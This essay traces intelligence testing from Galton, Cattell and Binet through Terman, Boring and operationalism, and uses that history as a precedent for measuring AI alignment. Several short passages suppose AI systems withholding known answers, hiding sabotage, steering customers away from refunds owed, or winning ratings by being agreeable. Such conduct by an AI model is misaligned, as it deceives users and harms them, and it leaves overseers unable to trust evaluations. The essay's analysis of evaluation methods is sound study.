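# Intelligence testing as a precedent for measuring AI alignment

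## The problem of measuring an undefined capacity, and the tests that failed

Intelligence testing scores people on set tasks and treats the scores as a measure of mental ability. It took shape in Britain, the United States and France between the 1880s and 1905. AI alignment is the degree to which an artificial intelligence system is disposed to act in line with a stated standard or the intentions of the people it works for. Developers and regulators want to measure alignment, but much like the early testers, they have plenty of behaviour to score and no agreed account of what the scores should represent.

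Intelligence and honesty are what psychologists call constructs, attributes that people infer from behaviour rather than observe directly. People make these inferences even without a definition. In 1921 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike guessed that people who sorted human behaviour into matters of intellect, character, skill, taste or temperament would agree in about ninety per cent of cases, but would agree very seldom if they had to draw absolute lines between these categories.

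### Two surveys of the experts

That year, the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published a symposium called *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, which gathered the views of fourteen leading investigators (Urbina and Dillon 2024, in *Intelligence*). Thorndike defined intellect as "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact". Colvin preferred the capacity to learn, Rudolf Pintner chose the ability to adapt to relatively new situations, and Lewis Terman equated intelligence with abstract thinking.

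These answers overlap but lead to different tests. A tester who follows Pintner should set unfamiliar problems, while one who follows Colvin can use a vocabulary list, on the theory that what a child has learned indicates how well the child learns. Colvin recognized that this inference holds only if everyone who takes the test has had the same opportunity to learn.

In 1986 the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise with twenty-four experts. *Human Abilities* (Sternberg and Kaufman, 1998) reports that the experts still emphasized learning and adaptation, but now also emphasized metacognition, the ability to understand and control oneself. The editors needed fifty-five categories to classify the answers, and Urbina and Dillon suspect that expert opinion had diverged further in the meantime. Sixty-five years of testing had produced some common themes but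 no definition of intelligence.

Parents and teachers also disagree about what intelligence is. Sternberg and Kaufman describe a study in San Jose, California, in which Latino parents tended to stress social competence, while Asian and Anglo parents stressed cognitive skill. Teachers leaned towards cognitive skill too. The closer a group's parents were to the teachers' view, the better that group's children did in school, and the rank order matched perfectly. Sternberg and Kaufman think teachers rewarded the children whose upbringing fitted the teachers' own view. If they are right, school marks partly reflect teachers' idea of intelligence, which makes them weaker proof that a test works.

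One way around the disagreement is to use an operational definition, which defines intelligence by the procedure used to measure it, such as the score on a named scale. Terman (1921) warned his colleagues against defining it solely in this way. Another way is to check whether the scores agree with a criterion, an outcome outside the test such as school grades. A criterion does not settle what intelligence is, but it can show that a test is worthless for a particular purpose.

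### The correlation coefficient

Researchers usually compare a test with a criterion using the correlation coefficient, *r*, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relation. It ranges from −1 to +1. At +1 the scores fit a straight line perfectly and rise together, at −1 they fit one perfectly but one set falls as the other rises, and at 0 they have no straight-line relation.

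Suppose five students take a test and also receive a grade, with 5 as the best mark on each.

| Student | Test | Grade | Test minus mean | Grade minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Both means are 3. The products add up to 8. The squared deviations add up to 10 for the test and 10 for the grade, so *r* is the sum of the products divided by the square root of 10 × 10, or 8/10 = 0.8. If the students had received the same five grades in the order 4, 1, 3, 5, 2, the products would add up to 0 and *r* would be 0.

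Even when test scores and grades correlate at 0.5, people with the same score still vary widely in their grades. Their spread is √(1 − *r*²) of the spread in the whole group, which is 87 per cent at *r* = 0.5. At *r* = 0.2 it is 98 per cent, and the prediction is hardly better than a guess. Wissler (1901), in *The Correlation of Mental and Physical Tests*, illustrated this with the height and weight of students, which correlated 0.66. The formula gives 0.75, so students of similar weight should still vary in height about three quarters as much as students in general. His data were close to this, with a typical variation of 4.6 cm overall and 3.5 to 3.8 cm within narrow bands of weight.

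### Galton's and Cattell's tests

Francis Galton, the English scientist who coined the word "eugenics", made the first attempt to measure intelligence. He thought intelligence depended on how keen a person's senses were (Minton, 1998, *Introduction to "New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level"*), and that this keenness was mostly inborn. Galton reasoned that knowledge of the outside world reaches the mind through the senses, so a person who perceives finer differences has more information to base judgements on. In the 1880s he opened a laboratory in London to measure the public. According to Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton*, he wanted such a laboratory to test sensory discrimination, reaction times, and memory for form and number, as well as take physical measurements.

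James McKeen Cattell brought the programme to the United States and coined the term "mental tests". His 1890 paper *Mental Tests and Measurements* argued that psychology could not become as exact as the physical sciences without experiment and measurement, and proposed a series of ten tests that took about an hour. The first six measured grip strength, the speed of an arm movement, the smallest gap at which two points on the skin feel like two, the pressure that causes pain, the smallest noticeable difference in weight, and the reaction time to a sound. The other four were naming colours, bisecting a line, judging a ten-second interval, and repeating letters after one hearing.

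There was sense in this list, though it is easy to laugh at now. Nine of the ten results were in units of weight, length or time, and the tenth was a count of letters, so laboratories could pool their figures. The theory behind the list was also respectable. If complex mental acts consist of simple ones, a person who is slow in every simple act ought to be slow in the complex ones. People also generally believed, as many still do, that a quick person is quick at everything.

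The programme lacked a check on its measures, as Galton himself noticed. In remarks printed at the end of Cattell's article, he advised comparing the measures with "an independent estimate of the man's powers" to find out which were instructive. He had in mind a short character sketch written by someone who knew the person. This was in effect a criterion, and Cattell's circle took eleven years to supply one.

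### Wissler's check at Columbia

By then Cattell was at Columbia College in New York, where his department tested sixty to seventy freshmen every year in sessions of about 45 minutes. Clark Wissler, a doctoral student, used the accumulated records to calculate the correlations among the tests and between the tests and the students' marks.

The speed tests barely correlated with one another. Reaction time correlated −0.05 with the time students took to cross out every A on a sheet of 500 capital letters, and 0.15 with the time they took to name a hundred colours. The highest correlation among the speed tests was 0.21, between crossing out A's and naming colours. Correlations between memory tests were slightly higher when the tasks were nearly identical. Recall of digits heard and recall of digits seen correlated 0.29 or 0.39, depending on the scoring. Recall of a prose passage, which Wissler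 called logical memory, had almost no correlation with recall of digits heard.

Then he turned to the criterion, the average mark across a student's courses.

| Measures compared | Students | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Class standing and reaction time | 227 | −0.02 |
| Class standing and marking A's | 242 | −0.09 |
| Class standing and naming colours | 112 | +0.02 |
| Class standing and word association time | 160 | +0.08 |
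| Class standing and auditory memory | 121 | +0.16 |
| Class standing and logical memory | 86 | +0.19 |
| Class standing and gymnasium grade | 119 | +0.53 |
| Mathematics and rhetoric | 222 | +0.51 |
| Latin and mathematics | 228 | +0.58 |
| Latin and Greek | 121 | +0.75 |

Marks in different college courses mostly correlated with each other at between 0.5 and 0.75, with the exception of French and rhetoric, at 0.30. Whatever made a student good at Latin also helped in mathematics, and the laboratory tests barely measured it. Wissler also combined each student's test results into one overall standing, using several methods, and again found no appreciable correlation with marks. He concluded that the tests gave no indication of the general worth of college students, and that the results gave reason to doubt whether general ability existed. The second conclusion went too far, since the correlations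 between course marks in his own table were evidence for general ability.

The gymnasium grade, which rested chiefly on faithful attendance, correlated with class standing at 0.53, about as well as one academic course did with another. Had one of Cattell's tests done as well, he could have announced a measure of intelligence. One plausible reading is that marks at Columbia rewarded diligence along with ability, so a test could agree well with marks by measuring diligence alone. If so, even a high correlation with marks would not have shown that a test measured intelligence.

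Minton reports that after 1901 psychologists generally abandoned Galton's approach. In France, Alfred Binet was already testing judgement and comprehension instead of the senses. In the 1921 symposium, Terman treated the matter as settled. He wrote that people of very low intelligence could react to a signal or cross out A's about as well as a genius.

### A second look at the failure

Terman's verdict was too strong, since later researchers have found that speed on simple tasks correlates modestly with intelligence. People with higher cognitive ability tend to have shorter and less variable reaction times, and *Reaction Time and Mortality from the Major Causes of Death* describes the correlation as moderate. In a related task, the subject sees two lines for a fraction of a second and says which is longer. Sternberg and Kaufman report that the exposure time a person needs correlates with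 IQ at about 0.4 in magnitude. The strength of the link between reaction time and intelligence also depends on age, as Der and Deary (2017) found in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, a study of 2,196 people from three age groups in the west of Scotland.

Wissler found nothing partly because his tests were short. Each student gave only three to five reactions, and the fifth correlated only 0.31 with the first, though 0.55 with the fourth. Random error of this sort pulls any correlation towards zero. Averaging more reactions reduces the error, and later researchers average many.

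The students were also too much alike, which hid part of the relationship Wissler was looking for. Columbia had chosen them by entrance examination, and he considered the group's homogeneity an advantage. In the worked example, the correlation drops from 0.8 among all five students to 0.5 if only C, D and E, the three with the best test scores, are admitted, although no one's score changes. Der and Deary's samples, by contrast, represented the general population.

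Neither explanation is complete. The course marks came from the same narrow group and still correlated strongly with each other. The test of marking A's was also fairly reliable: of 35 seniors who repeated it after four years, 25 held the same relative position they had held as freshmen. It therefore measured something stable about the students, yet its correlation with their marks was −0.09. Most likely, a real but modest relation shrank further at Columbia, to around 0.1. Chance could obscure a relation that small, because with 227 students, sampling error alone can shift a coefficient near zero by about 0.13 in either direction.

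Galton was right that performance on simple tasks is connected to intelligence, but the connection is too weak for schools to use in placing pupils. Even with a correlation of 0.4, the spread in IQ among people with identical scores on the simple task would still be 92 per cent of the spread in the general population.

### What measuring alignment would mean

Colvin ended his 1921 contribution by asking for a test of character. He had seen many students at Brown University whose results did not match their intelligence scores, and he attributed a considerable number of these cases to character. He wrote that whoever devised a reasonably valid test of it would earn a place equal to Binet's or higher, because the problem was more complicated. The Columbia testers had already made a crude attempt. Their record sheet had a four-grade scale on which the observer rated how "straightforward" the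 student was, after less than an hour's acquaintance.

Alignment is closer to character than to intelligence. Measuring it would mean giving an AI system a score for how it is disposed to act, relative to some standard, across many situations the tester never sees. People disagree about nearly every part of this.

Definitions of alignment differ in whose intentions they use as the standard. A system may answer to the company that trained it, the business that builds a product on it, and the person typing, and these can want different things. If a business wants its customer-service system to steer callers away from refunds they are owed, a system that does so is aligned with the business and misaligned with the caller, and the law may set a third standard. An alignment score therefore means little unless the testers specify whose intentions count.

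Another problem is distinguishing disposition from ability. A system may give a false answer because it lacks the right one or because it withholds it, and a simple accuracy test can't distinguish these cases. Similarly, a weak system can have no record of sabotage because it was incapable of any. A tester who ignores this difference will measure capability and call it alignment, or the reverse.

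It is also unclear whether alignment is one trait. The word covers honesty, obedience to instructions, unwillingness to do harm, and acceptance of correction. Some of these may occur together, but others can conflict, since a system that obeys every instruction will do harm when someone asks it to. People in Cattell's day assumed that quickness was a single trait until someone calculated the correlations between different measures of it and found them weak.

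A criterion for alignment tests is harder to find than it was for the tests at Columbia. The natural one is a system's conduct in real use, but the conduct that matters most may be rare or hidden, and some of it may be discovered only after it has done damage. Users' ratings are far easier to collect, but a system may earn higher ratings for being agreeable, much as students at Columbia seem to have earned higher marks for attending class.

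## How Binet built a scale without defining intelligence

Alfred Binet could build a working scale without defining intelligence because his task was narrow. In October 1904 the French minister of public instruction appointed a commission that included Binet to study the schooling of children who could not keep up with ordinary lessons. The commission ruled that no child should go to a special class without an examination, but it did not say what examiners should ask or how they should compare the child with others. *The Development of Intelligence in Children* (Binet and Simon, 1916), the English edition of Binet's papers with the physician Théodore Simon, describes how the two men tried to answer those questions.

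Doctors already sorted such children into three grades, idiot, imbecile and *débile* ("moron" in the American edition), but they disagreed about which children belonged in which grade. One child came to an asylum with four doctors' certificates, which read imbecile, idiot, feeble-minded and degenerate. Binet and Simon blamed the way doctors examined children more than the vocabulary. Each doctor formed a general impression, and very few could have named the sign that separated one grade from the next. A doctor in charge of an institution might also, without meaning to, grade children low on arrival and high on departure, which would make his treatment look more effective. A company that grades its own AI system before and after safety training faces the same temptation.

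### Thirty short tests

Binet's *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905) set out thirty tests in rough order of difficulty. He allowed about two minutes for each, because children tired after twenty minutes, and he varied the tests so that a short session would cover a wide range. He reluctantly dropped a five-minute exercise in memorizing a passage, because the examiner couldn't tell whether the child was paying attention. He had tried every test in the series repeatedly and discarded many others. He was impatient with psychologists who invented tests from theory and never tried them in a school.

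| Number in the 1905 series | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 | Tell a piece of chocolate from a wooden cube of similar size |
| 11 | Repeat three digits, such as 3, 0, 8 |
| 16 | Say how paper differs from cardboard, or a fly from a butterfly |
| 22 | Put five identical-looking boxes, of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 grams, in order of weight |
| 27 | Say what one must do before making a decision about a very important affair |
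| 29 | Watch the examiner fold a sheet in four and cut a notch in it, then draw the sheet as it will look unfolded |

Binet thought the core of intelligence was judgement, or good sense, and he cited Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, as proof that it did not depend on the senses. He used this idea to choose which tests to try, and the results of the trials to decide which to keep. For the same reason, examiners treated an absurd answer as a worse sign than a simple mistake. They tried to draw out absurd answers by asking for a button when there was none on the table, or by telling the child to find the "patapoum", a meaningless word, in a picture.

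### Age and teachers as criteria

To find out what ordinary children could do, Binet and Simon asked teachers for pupils of average intelligence who were in the right class for their age and an exact number of years old. They began with ten children from a nursery school and fifteen from a primary school, and the results they published in 1905 came from about fifty. The sample was tiny, but some of the differences were large.

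The five boxes, for example, separated the ages well. Binet and Simon counted how many places each box stood from its correct position and added up the errors over three attempts. Seven-year-olds averaged about eleven errors, nine-year-olds fewer than four, and eleven-year-olds between two and three. A booklet of long, nearly equal lines separated the ages much less. Out of twelve pairs, seven-year-olds misjudged 5.0 on average, nine-year-olds 4.2 and eleven-year-olds 3.5. Binet got three wrong, and a teacher got five. Some of the eleven-year-olds judged the lines better than intelligent adults did, which counts against Galton's hope of measuring intelligence through the senses.

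Binet used age as a criterion. People who disagree about the nature of intelligence can still agree that eleven-year-olds generally have more of it than seven-year-olds, so a test that older children do no better on is a poor candidate for measuring it. But this check is weak, because height and knowledge of coins also increase with age. Binet could not tell from age alone whether a test measured judgement or schooling.

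Teachers supplied a second criterion, because they could compare children of the same age. At one Paris school, Binet and Simon asked the director, Vaney, to mix pupils he considered backward with normal ones and not to reveal which were which. They thought this was essential, because an examiner who already knows the diagnosis will easily find signs of it. They later tested fourteen pupils who were three years behind in their schoolwork, and who turned out to be about two and a half years behind on the scale on average. But four of them were only one year behind on the scale, which was common among ordinary pupils.

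Binet and Simon did not always defer to teachers. The director of one school thought a boy called Ernest was backward, but Ernest's teacher disagreed. Binet and Simon sided with the director because their tests also indicated that Ernest was backward. This looks circular, since they had relied on teachers to establish the tests, but they also had a separate reason to doubt this teacher, who had been comparing Ernest with classmates several years younger. Still, the case shows how soon people can start to trust a scale over the kind of judgement they used to establish it.

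Alignment has no obvious counterpart to age. Newer AI models are generally more capable than older ones but not necessarily better aligned, so a tester can't pick out good items by checking which ones the newer models pass. The blind trial at Vaney's school would be easier to copy. A tester could mix ordinary models with ones that researchers had trained to misbehave, and see whether the test identifies them.

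### From a series to age levels

The 1905 series put tests in order but did not assign them to ages. In 1908 Binet and Simon published a scale of nearly sixty tests grouped by age, from three to thirteen. According to Minton, they placed a test at the age where at least 75 per cent of children passed it. A three-year-old should be able to point to nose, eyes and mouth, a seven-year-old to copy a diamond and repeat five digits, and a twelve-year-old to find three rhymes. They were surprised that children needed three years, from four to seven, to get from repeating three digits to repeating five, and that most could not recite the months in order until they were ten.

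Binet and Simon had dropped several of the 1905 tests, including the booklets of nearly equal lines and the traps for suggestible children. They had concluded that suggestibility was a poor guide to intellectual level, because very intelligent people can be credulous and a shy child may go along with a silly request out of politeness.

Binet and Simon then needed a rule for turning passes and failures into a level. There was no single test that every child of a given age failed. Ten nine-year-olds passed 44 of 50 attempts at the nine-year tests and 36 of 50 at the ten-year tests, and different children failed different tests. Binet and Simon therefore used the total number of tests passed. A child's level was the highest age at which he passed all the tests, with one failure allowed, plus a year if he passed at least five tests above that level, or two years if he passed at least ten. They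 called the rule arbitrary and warned that a different one would have given quite different results.

To check the scale, they tested 203 Paris schoolchildren. Of these, 103 scored exactly at their age level, 44 above it and 56 below it, and only 14 were two or more years off. This was roughly the balance they wanted, although the nine-year and ten-year levels hardly differed in difficulty. Binet revised the scale again in 1911, the year he died, and added results for fifteen-year-olds.

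By then the scale had reached the United States. Henry Goddard, who ran a research laboratory at an institution for "feeble-minded" children in New Jersey, thought it far too simple when he first read it. He tried it anyway and found that its results largely matched the institution's experience with the children. He wrote in his introduction to the English edition that his laboratory had distributed 88,000 record forms by 1916.

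### The limits Binet set

Binet wrote that his scale was a classification that "for the necessities of practice" was "equivalent to a measure". He did not think it measured intelligence the way one measures length, because a child's memory and judgement can't be added together like the lengths of two rods. The scale could show that one child stood above another, and how many years a child was behind the norm, but it gave no reason to believe that the step from age four to five was the same size as the step from nine to ten.

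Binet also refused to predict how children would develop. His examination dealt with the child's present state, and he left open whether a backward child could improve. Terman, however, predicted in *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1916) that about 2 per cent of schoolchildren would never develop beyond the level of an average child of eleven or twelve. Binet's procedure could not support such a claim, because it compared children of different ages at one time. Testing the claim would have required following the same children as they grew up.

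Binet expected parents to interfere. Those who wanted their child to stay in the ordinary school would insist that he understood everything, while those who wanted free board and lodging for him in an institution might even coach him to pretend to be deficient. Binet therefore relied on the child's own performance and treated the parents' account as secondary. This helps when parents exaggerate, but much less when the child has been coached well.

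By 1908 Binet and Simon also admitted that scores on their scale depended on schooling, vocabulary and what a child had picked up at home, as well as on intelligence. The scale missed attention and willpower, which matter a great deal in school. Binet and Simon had pupils cross out letters in a printed text, first beside the examiner and later among classmates with nobody supervising. Most of the pupils whom teachers considered inattentive did far less when unsupervised, which suggests that having an examiner beside them had helped them pay attention.

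### One child's score in four forms

In 1908, Binet and Simon examined René, a seven-year-old boy. He failed only one of the seven-year tests, naming four coins, so he reached the seven-year level. He also passed eight harder tests, enough to add one year but not two, which raised his level to eight. Binet called this a "mental level". Minton notes that American testers changed the term to "mental age", which implied an orderly course of development that Binet had not intended.

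Binet would have recorded only that René was a year ahead. The German psychologist William Stern objected in 1912 that a year does not mean the same thing at every age. A four-year-old with a mental age of two is in a very different position from a twelve-year-old with a mental age of ten. Stern therefore divided mental age by actual age, which gives 0.50 for the first child, 0.83 for the second, and 1.14 for René.

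Lewis Terman, at Stanford University, multiplied the quotient by 100 and called the result the intelligence quotient, or IQ. By this formula, René has an IQ of 114. Terman (1911), in *The Binet-Simon Scale for Measuring Intelligence*, had earlier reported a trial of the scale on about four hundred children near the university. His 1916 revision became known as the Stanford-Binet.

The quotient doesn't work for adults. Scores on these tests stop rising much sometime in the teens, but age keeps increasing. If an average person reaches a mental age of sixteen and stays there, his IQ is 100 at sixteen and 40 at forty, even though his mental age hasn't changed. Terman dealt with this by treating everyone over sixteen as sixteen, but this made adult IQs depend on a guess about when mental growth stops. When the US Army tested recruits during the First World War, psychologists put the average mental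 age of white draftees at about thirteen. Dividing by sixteen gives an IQ of about 81, well below the 100 that is supposed to be average.

The quotient had a problem with children too, because its spread varied with age. In the 1937 Stanford-Binet, the standard deviation (roughly the typical distance of scores from their mean) was about 13 points at age six and 20 at age twelve. A child who stayed one standard deviation above average would have gone from about 113 to 120 without moving up in rank among children of the same age.

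David Wechsler, a psychologist at Bellevue Hospital in New York, dropped the division in the adult scale he published in 1939. He compared each person with norms, the distribution of scores in a reference group of similar age. The formula is

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Binet's 203 children can stand in for René's reference group. Two were two years ahead of their age, 42 were one year ahead, 103 were at their age, 44 were one year behind and 12 were two years behind. The mean is 0.11 years behind, with a standard deviation of 0.83 years. René, at one year ahead, is therefore 1.34 standard deviations above the mean.

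| Score | Calculation | René's result |
|---|---|---|
| Mental age | 7 + 1 | 8 years |
| Stern's quotient | 8 / 7 | 1.14 |
| Terman's IQ | 100 × 8 / 7 | 114 |
| Deviation IQ | 100 + 15 × 1.34 | 120 |

This calculation is only a rough version of Wechsler's method, because it pools children from three to twelve, while he used point totals and separate age groups. But it shows that the same answers can give IQs six points apart, depending only on the formula.

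A deviation score also describes only a person's standing in a group. If every child improved by the same amount and the testers then drew up new norms, the average would still be 100. This would be a serious weakness in a measure of alignment, because a system could score 130 by behaving better than most others even if all of them were unsafe.

### What the builders decided

René's record shows how much a score depends on the choice of items. In 1905 Binet had ruled out anything that required reading or writing, but in 1908 he and Simon included both. René could barely read, and failed the reading and dictation tests for eight-year-olds. Without the reading and writing tests, he would have failed only one eight-year test, naming colours, and so reached the eight-year level directly. He would then have had exactly five passes above that level, enough to add another year, giving him a mental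 age of nine and an IQ of 129.

The test builders also chose whom to count as normal. Binet and Simon drew their 203 children from Paris boys' schools and stressed that they were working class. Terman based his analysis on 905 children aged five to fourteen and left out those born abroad. The 1937 revision used a larger sample from several parts of the United States, but included only white children born in the country. An IQ of 100 therefore meant the average of a different population in each version.

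Terman designed the scale so that the average IQ would be 100. He moved tests up or down the scale, and made the marking stricter or more lenient, until the typical child at each age had a mental age equal to his real one. This is a reasonable convention, like setting the freezing point of water at zero degrees Celsius, but it means that the average of 100 is not a discovery about children.

Sex differences called for a more debatable decision. In 1916 Terman found girls slightly ahead of boys until about thirteen, and he accepted the difference as real but too small to matter in practice. Boys did better on some items, such as arithmetical reasoning, and girls on others, such as finding rhymes. Terman and his colleague Maud Merrill dropped a few trial tests with the largest sex differences from the 1937 revision, *Measuring Intelligence*, because they considered them probably unfair. They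 may well have been right, but they were making a judgement about fairness before the final scores existed. Since a different mix of items could have put either sex ahead, similar averages on the finished scale can't show that boys and girls are equally intelligent.

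## The claim that intelligence is what the tests test

By the early 1920s the US Army had tested about 1.7 million men, but psychologists still had no agreed definition of intelligence. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring proposed using the tests to define it. His sentence "Intelligence is what the tests test" became famous, but people usually quote it without the surrounding sentences, which change its meaning.

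### Boring's argument

Boring began with what anyone could observe by testing large groups. People get very different scores. When they retake the same test, they can't change their scores much, however hard they try. A different test ranks them in roughly the same order. Adults' scores stay fairly steady, while children's scores rise until about age fourteen on average, and children mostly keep their rank among others of the same age.

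Boring concluded that psychologists must "at the start" define measurable intelligence as the capacity to do well in an intelligence test. He called this definition narrow and wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word than "intelligence". He meant the definition to hold only "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition", though the famous sentence sounds final when read on its own.

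Boring's argument depends mainly on each person's scores being stable and on different tests agreeing. If people's scores varied widely from one day to the next, there would be no lasting capacity to name, and if each test ranked people differently, there would be no reason to speak of a single capacity. Cattell's tests at Columbia hardly agreed with one another, so by Boring's reasoning they could not have defined intelligence even provisionally. Boring's observations show that the tests measure something, but not that it deserves to be called intelligence. Two tape measures also give stable results that agree, but they measure height. He kept the name "intelligence" for the practical reason that he saw no other starting point for a rigorous discussion.

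Boring also explained how to extend the definition by correlating test scores with some other ability. If the correlation was "60 percent", he wrote, that ability was about 60 per cent intelligence and 40 per cent something else. (Statisticians would now square the correlation, which gives 36 per cent.) He believed that the separate tests had a common factor, which he compared to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time.

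Boring soon went beyond his observations. Some competent army surgeons had scored low, and he inferred that they had taken longer to learn their profession, but he gave no evidence of when they had learned it.

### Lippmann's attack and Terman's reply

In the autumn of 1922 the journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the tests in six articles for the *New Republic*. Lothrop Stoddard, a white supremacist writer, had announced that the average mental age of Americans was only about fourteen. Lippmann (1922), in *Debunking Intelligence Experts*, called this nonsense, because the average adult cannot be less intelligent than the average adult. He thought the army's far larger sample should have replaced Terman's adult standard, which was based largely on about four hundred people. Boring saw no cause for alarm either, and wrote that by the same logic Americans were a nation of twenty-year-olds in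 height.

Lippmann's larger complaint was that the testers did not know what they were measuring. He compared them to a man sorting pebbles without scales. The man can hold one pebble in each hand, judge which is heavier, and put them all in order. He can then call the middle one normal, but he has not weighed anything. Lippmann argued that the tests likewise classified people without necessarily measuring their intelligence.

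In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, Lippmann (1922) quoted a correlation of 0.80 between two army tests, the written Alpha for men who could read English and Beta for those who could not. He accepted that the tests measured roughly the same capacities, but he thought they were all similar and might simply favour people who were good at puzzles. He imagined a committee that tested athletic ability with a sprint, some jumps, a punching machine and a little golf. Champions might beat poor athletes at all of these, but the committee would still have to show that its scores agreed with success in real sports.

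Terman (1922) replied sarcastically to Lippmann in *The Great Conspiracy*, but included some useful figures. Lippmann had pointed out that coin tosses would also produce a bell-shaped distribution of scores. Terman answered that when children took a test twice, their two scores nearly always correlated above 0.80, while two series of coin tosses would correlate at about zero. This ruled out chance as an explanation, but Lippmann had already said that he did not think the scores were that random.

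Lippmann and Terman also argued about time limits. Lippmann claimed that the army could have doubled the number of men with the top grade, A, by giving everyone more time. Terman replied that when 510 men took the test under both normal and doubled time, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.965. This shows that extra time hardly changed the men's order, but we can't work out from it how many would have got an A, because the correlation would be the same if every man had gained twenty points.

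Terman responded to the objection that a test could be useful in schools without measuring intelligence by writing that "possibly it depends upon one's definition". He then appealed to common sense, arguing that a child who had spent eight or ten years in school without passing the fourth grade was probably stupider than one who entered college at sixteen. He also conceded that the tests measured "native ability plus other things", in proportions nobody had settled.

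Lippmann used "intelligence" to mean the ability to deal with the problems of life, and Terman used it to mean something largely inborn, so neither man defined it by the tests. If they had adopted Boring's definition, they could have argued only about how the tested capacity was related to work, schooling and heredity, not about whether the tests measured intelligence. Boring did not write his article to settle their quarrel, and he added a note that it was not a reply to Lippmann's latest series, which had appeared after he wrote it.

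Lippmann and Terman disagreed less about schools than it seemed. Arnold-Forster points out in *Democracy and Expertise in the Lippmann-Terman Controversy* that Lippmann thought schools could classify children more coherently with the tests than without them, and Terman also wanted schools to use the tests for this.

In his last article, *The Future for the Tests*, Lippmann (1922) imagined a boy, Johnny, who gained thirty pounds one year, twenty-five the next and twenty the third. Johnny's weight might be 101, 102 and 101 per cent of the average for his age. These figures hardly change, but it would be silly to conclude that his diet had no effect. Boring later argued that because children mostly keep their rank, their intelligence is largely "predetermined" at five, though he left open whether heredity was the cause. Lippmann's example exposes a weakness in this argument, since a child who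 keeps the same rank may also have kept the same home and the same sort of school.

### Operational definitions in physics and psychology

Four years after Boring's article, the physicist Percy Bridgman published the general doctrine that people now associate with it. Bridgman had produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. The existing gauges broke down, so he had to keep inventing new ways to measure pressure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), the philosopher Hasok Chang finds it unsurprising that this experience led Bridgman to distrust concepts that nobody could measure.

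Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, began with length. To measure a house, a person lays a rod along it end to end and counts the rod lengths. To measure a large piece of land, a surveyor measures one line with a tape, measures the angles to distant points from each end, and calculates the other distances. The second method assumes that light travels in straight lines and that the geometry of light beams is Euclidean.

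Bridgman held that a concept is "synonymous" with the operations used to measure it. Measuring length with a rod and measuring it with a surveyor's instrument therefore define two concepts, which he called tactual and optical length. Strictly, they should have separate names. Physicists use one name because they have found no difference between the results where both methods work. Bridgman accepted this as a convenience, but warned that more accurate instruments might reveal a difference.

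Stanley Smith Stevens, a student of Boring's, promoted the idea in psychology. He wrote that "to experience is, for the purpose of science, to react discriminately". Under this rule, a psychologist would judge whether a listener hears a difference between two tones by checking if the listener responds to them differently. In 1935 Stevens predicted that defining concepts in this way would be the revolution to end all revolutions.

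Bridgman was not pleased with Stevens's view of operations. He thought a scientist had to perform and check them for himself, while Stevens valued them because they were public. By 1936 Bridgman was saying privately that he had washed his hands of Stevens. He also admitted later that calling concepts "synonymous" with operations went too far when people took it out of context. The strict doctrine therefore had few wholehearted defenders, but anyone who treats a test score as settling how intelligent a person is relies on it.

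### Two tests and one child

Suppose two intelligence tests correlate at 0.8, as Alpha and Beta did, and both have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Children who score 120 on the first test average 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 116 on the second, with a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 9. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one in six of these children will score 107 or lower on the second test, at least one standard deviation below the group's average.

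The first test puts her in the top tenth of children and the second only in the top third. If her school has an advanced class for the top tenth, it has to decide which result to use.

A strict operationalist can't say, as most people would, that at least one of the tests mismeasured her intelligence. On this view, the two tests are different operations, so they define two different intelligences. She has 120 of one and 107 of the other, and neither test can be wrong about the intelligence it defines. The school can ask which score is more useful for choosing pupils, but not how intelligent she really is. This position isn't absurd, since a school may not need to know anything else.

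The strict view also allows for some error. If the girl takes the first test five times and her score varies between 114 and 124, an operationalist can study how much it varies and try to reduce it. But if she is still learning the language the test is written in, he can't say that this makes all her scores too low.

The army used Beta for men who could not read English because it would learn little about them from the written test, Alpha, except that they could not read it. If intelligence is strictly what a test tests, a man who scored zero on Alpha because he could not read it simply had no Alpha intelligence, and Beta corrected nothing. This is hard to accept, and Boring did not believe it. He expected different tests to disagree somewhat, and explained the disagreement by the special abilities each required in addition to intelligence.

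### Too many concepts

The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that Bridgman's rule would give science an endless number of concepts. Taken literally, the rule implies that Alpha measures one intelligence with normal time and another with double time, even though the two sets of scores correlate at 0.965. The 1916 and 1937 versions of the Stanford-Binet would measure two more. A researcher who found that scores on one version predicted school marks would have learned nothing about the other version.

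Bridgman thought that scientists should show, rather than assume, that two methods measure the same thing. This is good advice for intelligence tests, because two tests that correlate at 0.8 can differ by 13 points on the same child, whereas a rod and a surveyor's instrument give the same length to within the accuracy of the measurements.

A more moderate operationalist can also limit the number of concepts by keeping only the useful ones, and can match scores on one test to scores on another. Army psychologists matched scores this way when they converted their results into mental ages. The conversion made the tests comparable, but it also let Stoddard write about adults as if they were fourteen-year-olds. Matched scores can still mean different things. Still, Hempel's objection is more a reason for testers to keep careful records than to give up operational definitions.

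### Whether a test can be wrong

A more damaging objection is that a strict operationalist can't improve a test. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that if the test defines the concept, there is no point in asking whether the test is valid. On the strict view, Binet started measuring something else, rather than improving his scale, when he dropped his traps for suggestible children.

Chang, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an eighteenth-century case that shows what is missing. The potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the temperature of his kilns, but no existing thermometer worked in heat that melted glass and boiled mercury. He instead measured how much pieces of clay shrank, and assumed that they shrank in proportion to the temperature. Since no other thermometer worked in that range, by the strict rule his scale could not be wrong. But when he converted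 it to Fahrenheit, one of his furnaces came out at 21,877 degrees, which was far too high.

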